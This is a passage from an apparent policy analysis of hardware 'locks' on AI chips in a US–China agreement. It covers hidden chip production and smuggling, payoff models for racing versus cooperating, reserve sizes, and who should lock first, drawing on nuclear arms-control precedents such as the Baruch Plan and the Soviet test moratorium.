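**Counting memory** would make the gap much smaller. The hidden chips would need 3.8 million HBM stacks a year, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million in 2026. If inspectors tracked CXMT's output and every remaining foreign stack, most of the hidden dies would have no HBM. If inspectors missed 5% of 2 million stacks, those stacks would be enough for 12,500 chips a year, compared with 480,000 hidden pairs of dies.

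A count of HBM would miss half of the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects in 2026, because they use slower memory. The check would also become less restrictive as CXMT grew, because the memory missed by a 5% error in a much larger output could supply a serious project.

**Counting at the packaging plants** would cover chips with either kind of memory, but a packaging plant could overstate its failures too. If 160,000 chips entered packaging each month and the plant declared that 75% survived when 85% did, it could hide 16,000 chips a month.

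The simplest remedy is for inspectors to count the rejected dies and watch a machine crush them. At a declared yield of 40%, the factory would have 480,000 supposedly faulty dies to throw away each month. Crushing them all would destroy the 80,000 good ones, and nobody would need to know the true yield. The draft agreement already treats broken AI chips as working until somebody certifies their destruction. Extending that rule to bare dies seems cheap and fairly unintrusive.

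Inspectors could also pick ten wafers at random and have them tested. Of the 800 dies, about 400 would work if the true yield were 50%, compared with 320 at the declared yield. Chance would usually move the result by fewer than 30 dies. Faults tend to cluster on particular wafers, so inspectors might want to test a few dozen. They would need Huawei's test equipment.

None of this would catch wafers that the factory never declared as AI wafers. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC printed AI chips on 5% of those wafers and labelled them as phone wafers, it could make 60,000 hidden chips a month at a 50% yield, more than the false yield would hide. Inspectors would therefore have to check every design the plant printed, including those of companies with no part in the agreement.

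### Dies that Huawei already had

A material balance also needs an accurate opening stock, which could be hard to establish. Huawei bought TSMC dies through front companies, in violation of American export controls, and estimates of how many it bought differ. CSIS puts the number at more than 2 million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. The difference would be enough for 450,000 two-die chips, about as many as the factory in the example would hide in 11 months.

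TSMC is at the centre of the concentrated supply chain that is supposed to make tracking easy. It knew how many wafers it was making but apparently not who they were really for. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* names Sophgo, a chip company, as the intermediary. The teardown of a 910C was good evidence of where its dies came from, but a teardown requires a finished chip and doesn't show how many others exist.

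Huawei had its stock of dies before sanctions closed the route. Patel and colleagues say that the stock sustained Ascend production through 2024 and 2025, and in September 2025 they expected it to last up to nine more months. It would have been easy to store, since 2.9 million dies the size of the 910C's contain only about 1.5 cubic metres of silicon.

The stock also makes current production harder to estimate. IEEE ComSoc, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei's plan to use up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 included dies it already had. An inspector who compared SMIC's wafers with Huawei's finished chips would find more chips than the wafers could yield, and might suspect a secret production line when the extra dies came from an old purchase. A reciprocal bargain would need China to declare such stocks at the start, including those it bought illegally, and an amnesty might help.

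TSMC screened its customers, but no inspectors followed its dies to a declared data centre. The monitoring in the draft agreement would probably have caught this much earlier.

### Chips that disappear after the sale

Inspectors also have to follow chips after they leave the factory. American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. More than half were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of those when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

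The gap doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China, since some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. But it was large, and people had noticed problems early:

- In November 2023, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that the company then had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.
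- In late 2024, US officials inspected its Malaysian data centre and became more suspicious, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*.
- In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other Nvidia customers went on supplying it.
- In December 2026, Huang told the House that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to the best of his knowledge. Two days later, his Senate statement said only that he hadn't believed it was doing so, as Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out.

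On 5 December, two years after the inspection, McGuire wrote that the number of diverted chips was still unknown. Nvidia's sales records helped only a little because the company sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* adds that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside servers.

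Other records cover only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It thinks the true total is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI found patterns in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia alone.

A single inspection would not solve this. Tom's Hardware reports that companies have allegedly removed chips from servers after inspectors left, or set up data centres just to pass an audit. Inspectors would need to record serial numbers, leave cameras and come back. Locks that needed an American signature would also help, at least on new chips. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but this will not help find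 chips that have already been exported.

If Nvidia and the US government couldn't establish where Megaspeed's chips were, Beijing could conclude that an American declaration might be wrong even if Washington made it in good faith. A secret American project could also buy its chips through small cloud companies abroad.

A treaty with inspectors should work faster than export enforcement, but a two-year delay would be very damaging. In the factory example, China would have about 960,000 hidden chips by then, equivalent to roughly 740,000 H100s before packaging losses. In Gan's scenario, the follower needs only 12 months of secret work to catch up.

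## Working out whether the leader can afford the lock

A long delay in finding hidden chips would hurt the United States only if China could gain something from them and wanted to take the risk. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of China's choice. It leaves out a great deal, but readers can work through it by hand and easily see which assumptions the answer depends on.

### The payoff model

Two states have agreed to limit AI development, and each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the limits too and both race. The model uses four quantities:

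- **U(C)** is the value a state places on the agreement lasting, with roughly today's balance of power. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1, so it is the unit for the other values.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A state with U(W) = 2 values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI systems.
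- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, or break the agreement.

Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither state gains by defecting as long as:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The left-hand side is the expected value of defecting, referred to below as the "score". In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. If the two sides are evenly matched, quick detection would keep that chance close to 0.5.

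Both inputs are judgement calls. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might have a U(W) from 2 to 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would be close to 1. The 10% is based on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double that 5% because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers were asked about. The choice of U(W) matters a lot. If it were 2 instead of 1.5, the defector's chance would have to stay below 0.56.

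In the paper, cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chances if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but that threshold doesn't follow from the inequality. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives 1 − 1/U(W) instead. When U(W) is 1.5, P(doom) therefore has to exceed 33%, not 67%, so cooperation is stable at lower levels of danger than the paper suggests. For a state that values winning more than twice as much as the agreement, the corrected threshold is higher than the paper's.

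A score below 1 means that an existing agreement can last, but the two governments may still not reach one, because racing is also stable if each expects the other to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find something similar in a more elaborate model of two competing companies. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last when the risk is in between.

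### When one side is ahead

The United States and China start from unequal positions. Suppose the United States would have an 80% chance of winning if it raced, and China would have a 50% chance if it broke the agreement first. The two figures don't have to add up to 100%, because each assumes a different country gets the head start.

The US score is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the US does slightly better by staying out. China's score is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, so China joins. The US would join only if it put the danger above about 17%, or if it valued winning less than 1.39 times as much as the agreement.

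Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about this case, writing that joining may still be in the interest of a leader with an 80% chance, given plausible values. That is true for some plausible values, but not for those in their own main example. They also suggest that the side that is behind could offer concessions, which would raise the leader's U(C). Here the concessions would have to make the agreement 8% more valuable to Washington. That sounds small, but nobody knows how much guaranteed supplies of rare earths, for example, would raise U(C).

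Washington also has to consider that China might cheat. If Washington put the danger at 25%, staying out would be worth 0.90 and a lasting agreement still 1. But if China cheated and gained an 80% chance of winning, the United States would be left with 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or about 0.23. Signing would be worthwhile only if Washington thought the chance of this was below about 13%.

Whether China would cheat depends on its position after signing, which hidden production could change. Suppose each country had locked all its chips and hidden none. If China stopped licensing American chips, the United States could stop licensing Chinese ones, and neither would have an obvious advantage. At a 50% chance of winning, China's score would stay at 0.68. But if China had several hundred thousand hidden chips running while every American chip was locked, its chance of winning might be 95%, which would raise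 its score to 1.28. China could therefore sign in good faith and later have a strong reason to cheat, even if its values stayed the same.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when each company sees the other's progress only after a delay, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### How many unlocked chips a cheat would have

The payoff model takes the chance of winning as given. A rough count of chips helps show what that chance might be. The following calculation is illustrative, and its three inputs are assumptions:

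- China secretly makes 24,000 H100-equivalents a month, close to what the factory with the false yield could hide after packaging losses. That is about a third of the rate at which Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.
- The United States takes 12 months to discover this.
- It then takes another 6 months to get its locked chips working again, for example by persuading third countries to sign new licences.

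By the end, China has 24,000 × (12 + 6) = 432,000 unlocked H100-equivalents.

If the United States had kept 4 million H100-equivalents unlocked, China's 432,000 hidden H100-equivalents would equal only 11% of that reserve. The discovery would be alarming, but the United States would still be well ahead. If the United States had locked all its chips and China stopped signing licences, it would have no working chips to match China's 432,000. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in two years. If the work could be divided perfectly among them, 432,000 could finish it in just over a month.

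The table changes the inputs. Except in the last row, each case makes one change to the original calculation.

| Case | China's unlocked H100-equivalents | Share of a 4 million reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 432,000 | 11% |
| Hidden output is 12,000 a month | 216,000 | 5% |
| Hidden output is 48,000 a month | 864,000 | 22% |
| Detection takes 3 months | 216,000 | 5% |
| Detection takes 24 months | 720,000 | 18% |
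| Restoring American chips takes 12 months | 576,000 | 14% |
| China also hides 660,000 smuggled chips | 1.09 million | 27% |
| China stops locking any new chips once caught | 838,000 | 21% |
| As above, with Taiwan cut off and a 32-month wait for new American chips | 1.89 million | 47% |

The original calculation favors the United States too much in one respect. It assumes that China would keep making 24,000 hidden chips a month after Washington discovered them, but China would then have no reason to hide its production. It seems more realistic that China would leave locks off everything it made, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, which would nearly double its total.

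Chips that China already had could matter more than its hidden production. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips have no locks, and Beijing might not want to admit to having them. At the top of the range, they would bring China's total to half of the 4 million reserve. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find, would add only a quarter of a percentage point to that share.

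The Taiwan case is the worst in the table only because it assumes the United States waits for new chips. China's own output falls to about 50,000 H100-equivalents a month in that crisis. If the United States could unlock its existing chips in six months, China would have 588,000 H100-equivalents by then, instead of the 1.89 million it would have if the United States waited for new chips. A reliable way to release the locks without China's signature would therefore help the United States more than almost any plausible increase in chip production outside Taiwan.

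### What share of its chips the leader could lock

The size of the reserve the United States needs depends on how much risk it will accept. One possible standard is that it should keep the 80% chance of winning it had outside the agreement, even if China cheats. If each country's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' unlocked chips, the reserve has to be four times as large as China's unlocked stock.

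That rule probably overstates how much chips matter. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress. China's 432,000 chips, 11% of a 4 million chip reserve, could then support research about a third as fast as the reserve could. The United States would need 16 times as many unlocked chips as China to research four times as fast.

The next table applies both standards to an American stock of 30 million H100-equivalents. The reciprocal cases assume that the United States can stop every declared Chinese chip. The unilateral cases assume that China stops signing licences on the first day. All of China's chips stay unlocked in these cases, so China starts with about 1.8 million on its own territory, adds its normal output and has no reason to hide any chips.

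| Arrangement | China's unlocked H100-equivalents | American share locked, four-to-one reserve | American share locked, sixteen-to-one reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal, hidden output only | 432,000 | 94% | 77% |
| Reciprocal, no new locks once caught | 838,000 | 89% | 55% |
| Reciprocal, as above with Taiwan cut off | 1.89 million | 75% | None |
| Unilateral | 2.35 million | 69% | None |
| Unilateral, with Taiwan cut off | 3.4 million | 55% | None |

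With reciprocal locks and no crisis over Taiwan, the United States could probably lock between half and nine-tenths of its chips. With a unilateral lock, it could lock about two-thirds under the four-to-one standard and none under the stricter one. These shares are much less certain than they look. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing is in the United States, slightly more than the share used to calculate the 30 million figure, but using IFP's estimate would change the results by only a few percentage points.

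Reciprocal locks are worth the extra trouble only if the locks on Chinese chips work. If Huawei's chips contained a bypass, the United States would face the outcome in one of the table's unilateral rows, after signing an agreement based on the reciprocal ones.

The payoff model supports the same conclusion. Under a unilateral lock on every American chip, China could have a 95% chance of winning by withholding licences, without hiding anything. Its score would be 1.28 from the first day, and it would have good reason to hold back only if it estimated the danger at above 30%. A four-to-one reserve would cut China's chance of winning to 20% and its score to 0.27.

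The United States might need far fewer unlocked chips to deter China than to protect itself if deterrence failed. If China has 432,000 hidden chips, its chance of winning falls below 74% once the United States has about 152,000 unlocked, or 0.5% of its stock. But this relies on China valuing winning no more than 1.5 times as much as the agreement. If China valued winning twice as much as the agreement, the gamble would be worthwhile, and the United States would have few unlocked chips to respond with. A government would be unwise to rely on a guess about how much its rival values winning.

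A large reserve would worry Beijing. Four million unlocked H100-equivalents is more than all the computing that Chinese firms can use at home and abroad. If Beijing insisted that the United States keep no more unlocked chips than the 1.8 million on Chinese territory, the United States would have to lock at least 94% of its stock, which meets the four-to-one standard only in the mildest case. In every other row, no share of locked chips would satisfy both governments. China might also ask for its own reserve, but each chip in it would require four or 16 more in the American reserve.

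A better compromise might be to fit the reserve chips with guarantee processors that can report how the chips are used but can't block their use. Beijing would then have some warning if the United States began using the chips for forbidden work. Washington could also agree to spread the chips over many sites, which would make them harder to combine for one large training run. Both measures would reduce the threat to China without giving it a veto over the chips the United States would need in an emergency.

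### Which assumptions change the answer

Several assumptions in the payoff model are doubtful, and changing some of them reverses the American decision. The table scores three cases: the United States racing with an 80% chance of winning, China defecting with a 50% chance, and China defecting with a 95% chance because every American chip is locked. A score above 1 favours racing or defecting.

| Change to the model | United States at 80% | China at 50% | China at 95% |
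|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| P(doom) is 20% | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| Winning is worth 2 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| Losing is worth 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Losing is worth 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| Catastrophe is worth −1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| An even chance that nobody wins decisively | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.09 |

The last column stays above 1 throughout. Moderate changes to the model can make signing worthwhile for the United States, but none of the changes in the table makes it safe to lock every chip while China may be hiding some.

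Aarne and Petrie assume that losing is worth zero, but admit that this is unrealistic, since a government would presumably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If losing has some value, racing becomes more attractive. China's decision at 50% reverses once losing is worth more than about 0.72, because it then risks little by gambling.

The United States has more reason to join if catastrophe is worse than losing. Even with the danger at only 10%, it would join if catastrophe were worth less than −0.8, which doesn't seem extreme for an outcome that could include human extinction. If losing were worth 0.5, that threshold would fall to −1.7. The result therefore depends most on how catastrophe compares with losing, and the original model gives them the same value.

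*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the two outcomes and finds that the leader is more willing to pause than its rival, the opposite of the result here. In its model, a joint pause preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader can still expect to win later and more safely. With a leader at 80%, a winner-takes-all race, a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas have the leader joining a pause if catastrophe is at least 0.04 times as bad as winning is good. The rival joins only if catastrophe is at least about 3.1 times as bad.

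Which model fits better depends on the terms of the agreement. If China could use its key to hold the United States at an equal balance of power indefinitely, Washington would be giving up its lead, as Aarne and Petrie assume. If both countries paused for a fixed period and could then continue, Washington would keep much of its lead, and the model by Roussel and colleagues would fit better. Washington should find the second kind of agreement easier to accept, but Beijing would like it less because it preserves much of the American lead.

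Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If the balance of power survives a race that nobody wins decisively, the United States does better to sign when the chance of a decisive victory is below about 56%. For China at 95%, cheating stops being worthwhile only when that chance is below about 26%. But doubts about decisive victories also weaken the case for a lock, which is meant to reassure a rival that fears one.

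**Chips stand in for capability.** If a country's chance of winning equaled its share of the chips, the United States would have a 94% chance today and would join the lock only if it put the danger above 29%. Its true chance is probably lower because ideas spread to rivals. In Gan's scenario, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's knowledge. Better secrecy might therefore slow a cheat more than a larger reserve would.

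Forecasts of how quickly hidden chips could produce a dangerous lead differ widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower catches a paused leader in 12 months, but it works at full national speed and only has to reach a frontier that has stopped moving. The 432,000 hidden chips would be about a quarter of the computing power on Chinese territory, so the time needed in this case is probably between those two figures.

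A secret advance can also lose value over time. Parshall notes that under a strict agreement, a training run of more than about two years isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. At recent rates of progress, the same formula puts the limit at less than nine months. But a successful agreement slows progress, so a cheater's secret advance stays useful for longer.

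**Both sides agree on the danger.** This assumption may be the hardest to defend, because each government would act on its own estimate of the danger, and the two estimates could differ. Suppose Washington put the danger at 25% and Beijing put it at 10%. Washington would sign, because staying out would be worth only 0.90. If hidden chips later gave China an 80% chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.08 to Beijing, so it would cheat. If Beijing had also put the danger at 25%, cheating would have been worth 0.90 and it would have kept the agreement.

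A government that is very worried about AI is therefore the most willing to accept a lock and can easily overestimate how much its rival has to fear from a race. Beijing would also have reason to exaggerate its worry, because that would make its promise to keep the agreement more believable. Washington would do better to size its reserve assuming that Beijing thinks the danger is small.

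## Deciding who locks first

A reserve of unlocked chips limits what the United States could lose if an agreement failed. But one side has to fit locks first and take the risk that the other won't follow.

### Four ways to begin

The simplest way is for the United States to lock some of its chips, give China a key and wait. The two countries could also lock matched batches, starting each new batch only after inspectors have checked the last one. The United States could instead lock first but set the locks to lapse on a certain date unless China joins. Or both countries could begin with chips that only report on their use, and switch on blocking later.

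| Sequence | What China learns | What the United States loses if China does nothing | How the United States gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock first and wait | Washington will accept a Chinese veto over some of its chips | Sole control of those chips, with no end date | With China's signature, a release clause or new chips |
| Matched batches | Washington keeps its word repeatedly, on a small scale | Sole control of one unmatched batch | It locks no more, but needs a release for earlier batches |
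| Locks that lapse | Washington will accept a veto for a few months | Sole control of those chips until the date | It waits for the date |
| Reporting, then blocking | How many chips Washington declares and roughly what they do | Some secrecy | It stops reporting |

The United States would give up little by making a small first lock, but it would also do little to reassure Beijing. If it locked 5% of its chips, 28.5 million H100-equivalents would stay unlocked. Such a lock would mainly show that the technology works and that Washington can hand over a key. Locking most of the chips would reassure Beijing far more, but it would also make cheating much more tempting.

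If the governments locked chips in matched batches, they would have to agree on what counts as a match. If each locked the same amount of computing power, China would have locked all 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory by the time the United States had locked 6% of its own. If each locked the same share of its computing power, the United States would lock about 17 H100-equivalents for every one that China locked. The United States would prefer equal amounts, and China would prefer equal shares.

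Every new chip would also need a lock from the beginning, with the batches covering older ones, because production could otherwise outpace locking. Suppose each country locked 10% of its starting stock every three months but left new chips unlocked. At 2026 production rates, China would finish the first year with about 2.2 million unlocked H100-equivalents and the United States with almost 35 million. Even though both had kept their promises, they would have more unlocked computing power than when they started.

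Whereas Aarne and Petrie propose that a chip shut down when its rules expire, a chip with a lapsing lock would have to keep running after the date and stop requiring a Chinese signature. Its American owner would then have a reason to make its onboard clock run fast, so Chinese engineers would want to examine the clock as carefully as the licence check. The governments would also need to agree on a test of whether China had joined, such as inspectors working at certain named plants by the date. Otherwise Beijing might worry that Washington would never be satisfied.

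Starting with reports is the safest option, though the hardware has to be ready for blocking later. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for reporting, but the makers would have to replace it before the chips could start blocking.

Blocking could begin with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". During the reporting stage, a government might claim to have lost chips that it had really moved to a secret site. If the chips needed licences, the other government could refuse to license the missing ones. This wouldn't harm an honest owner, which couldn't use lost chips anyway, so it seems a good first test of a veto.

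Any fixed length for each stage, such as six months, would be partly a guess. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that nuclear inspectors can time their visits by calculating how quickly a state could make enough material for one bomb. There is no comparable calculation for AI, because nobody can reliably predict what a given amount of computing will produce.

### Why a costly first step can reassure

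A peaceful government can't prove its intentions by announcing them, because an aggressive government would announce the same thing. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) describes two ways to make a signal more believable. A leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down, such as anger from voters. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

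Fearon's model explains how a state can show that it will fight, whereas a leader in AI would want to show that it won't attack. Its signal would have to hurt an aggressive leader more than a peaceful one. Spending money on fitting locks wouldn't do this, since both would spend the same amount. A Chinese veto would work better, because it would do the most harm to an American government that wanted to use its chips against China. A peaceful government would still have to worry about blackmail, but it would have less reason to expect China to use the veto.

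A lock also differs from mobilisation in how it affects the chance of winning. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) notes that mobilising troops both costs money and raises the chance of winning a war, and finds that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. Locking chips also costs money, but it lowers the chance of winning a race. The United States would be reassuring China by giving up some of its ability to respond if China cheated.

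*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the other side does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them by keeping its promise. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low.

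That suggests the United States could put some new chips in sealed storage under joint guard and release them as it fitted locks to other chips. Chips lose value quickly, so even a few months in storage would be a real cost. People's behavior in an experiment is only weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership would respond, but the idea seems cheap enough to try.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, sets out when reassurance can work. Trustworthy states have to be willing to take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A simplified example shows why. Suppose there is a 40% chance that China will respond to a first step. A peaceful United States would gain 4 from mutual cooperation, an aggressive one would gain only 1, and either would lose s, the size of the step, if China did nothing. Going first is worthwhile if:

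0.4 × gain > 0.6 × s

The peaceful government would accept a step of up to about 2.7, and the aggressive one would accept a step of up to about 0.7. China would learn nothing from a step of 0.5, because either government would take it. A step of 2 would convince China that the government is peaceful, because the aggressive one wouldn't risk it.

The example depends on the peaceful government having more to gain. Patell and Guest worry that an aggressive leader might value a calm rival even more, for instance if the leader needed two more quiet years to build an overwhelming lead. In that case, a larger sacrifice would prove nothing, and only a veto that still worked after those two years would help. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, and in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* they report strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. But the experiments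 can't show which kind of American government would gain more from a lock.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual approach in 1962, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). According to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Osgood wanted a state to announce each step publicly, invite a response, and keep taking steps for a considerable time even if no response came. It would take greater risks only as the other side reciprocated. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary. These two aims conflict for chip locks, because a lock that is easier to reverse reassures the rival less.

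President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union agreed to stop its own, and within ten days the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. They also made matching cuts in troops and in the production of bomb material. But as Clinton St. Quarterly notes, neither side made a concession that closed off its future options, and testing continued underground. By autumn the exchange was stalling, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. The episode is good evidence that a modest step can start a series of others, but much weaker evidence for giving a rival the key to a large share of a country's computing.

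### If China takes the key and keeps building

The obvious objection is that China could accept the American concession and go on making unlocked chips. Following Osgood's advice to continue even if China doesn't respond immediately would make this worse, because each month of waiting would add to China's stock of unlocked chips.

Washington would also learn little from seeing China keep making chips, because Beijing would do so whether it planned to exploit the bargain or meant to honour it but feared that Washington would change its mind. Suppose Washington thought these two intentions equally likely, and expected Beijing to keep building 80% of the time if it was honest and always if it was not. Seeing China build would lower Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing was honest only from 50% to 44%.

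It could learn more by asking for something an exploitative government would find hard to give. Suppose it asked to put inspectors in the plants that package AI chips, and expected an honest government to agree 60% of the time and an exploitative one 10%. A yes would raise the estimate to 86%, and a no would lower it to 31%. The request would have to cover all the relevant plants, because an exploitative government might open one and hide chips in another. If an exploitative government would agree to a narrower request 40% of the time, a yes would raise the estimate only to 60%.

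So the objection is strong against locking first and waiting, but fairly weak when the next American step depends on access to Chinese factories. It can't be answered completely, because China could let inspectors in, collect several American batches and then expel the inspectors.

### What happened when nuclear powers moved first

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | American and Soviet cuts, 1991 |
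|---|---|---|---|
| What the first mover offered or gave up | The United States offered to give up its bombs once controls worked | The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests | The United States withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons |
| How others could check | An international authority would have run or inspected nuclear plants | Earthquake sensors | Almost no formal checks |
| What came back | A counterproposal to ban the bomb first | No American pause | Similar Soviet cuts within days |

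**The Baruch Plan** is the closest match to the chip problem, because the leader made the offer while its rival was building its own supply. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only after the control system was working. Baruch argued in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

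Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb first and discuss enforcement afterwards, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first. The Soviet side also argued that it could not negotiate fairly while the United States had a monopoly, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

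A different order might not have helped. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. He approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this doesn't mean he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. One of Baruch's aides concluded at the time that even stopping American bomb production would not have persuaded Moscow to accept inspection. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a 2021 study by Zaidi and Dafoe, finds that support for radical control schemes can be broad but tenuous and cynical. Beijing or Washington could likewise praise chip locks in public without intending to accept any.

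The comparison breaks down because the Soviet Union had no bombs to give up in 1946, whereas China has working AI chips and could lock some of them on the first day. That makes matched batches possible now. The 1946 episode also shows only how a rival responded to a conditional offer, because Washington never made the first sacrifice.

**The Soviet moratorium** is a better test of moving first. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported early confusion over whether the halt depended on American agreement. The moratorium was supposed to end that December. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* (1986), Gorbachev extended it to the end of March, then until the next American test, and then, after that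 test and the Chernobyl accident, to August. He later extended it to January 1987.

The United States refused throughout to join the moratorium. A State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in American security interests (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). American analysts were also unconvinced, despite what the Soviet Union gave up by not testing. FBIS Trends (1986), a US government publication on foreign media, judged that the August extension was aimed mainly at Western critics of the Reagan administration. It also suggested that Gorbachev might be under pressure at home to resume testing.

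By December 1986, Soviet officials thought that waiting any longer might harm their security. Their secret memo, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), reported 23 American tests during the Soviet halt, while the public statement in the Los Angeles Times (1986) gave 24. The memo proposed that the Soviet Union resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, keep to about its earlier rate, and offer to stop again whenever the United States did. This would preserve most of the political benefit of the halt. The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed later that month.

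The United States could copy this plan with locks that lapse and a standing offer to restore them whenever China joined. But Moscow's repeated extensions are a reason for caution, because a rival that has seen one deadline move will expect the next one to move too. The comparison also makes chip locks look better than they are. Moscow kept its whole arsenal during the moratorium and could resume testing without anyone's permission, while a chip that needs a Chinese signature may stop working before the lock lapses. And although distant sensors could detect most nuclear explosions, nobody can detect a bypass in a lock from outside the country.

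**The 1991 cuts** are the most encouraging case. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take such weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. On 5 October Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to testing. The two leaders didn't negotiate a treaty or arrange inspections, and American officials later said Russia had not kept all of its promises.

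George H. W. Bush had unusually good reasons to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons first in 1991. The Soviet bloc in Eastern Europe had collapsed, so the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany. After the failed coup that August, he also wanted Soviet warheads moved to safer places before the country broke up. Both sides kept thousands of long-range weapons. The United States has no similar surplus of frontier AI chips, and China is not collapsing. Washington could lock its oldest chips first and lose about as little as it did by giving up nuclear artillery, but Beijing would learn little from such a small sacrifice.

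### What could stand in for a Chinese lock

If China wouldn't lock its chips, or nobody could trust the locks, the United States might try to get some of the same protection through trade. A good substitute would have to limit China's unlocked computing, work quickly and keep working for years, and none of the obvious candidates does all three.

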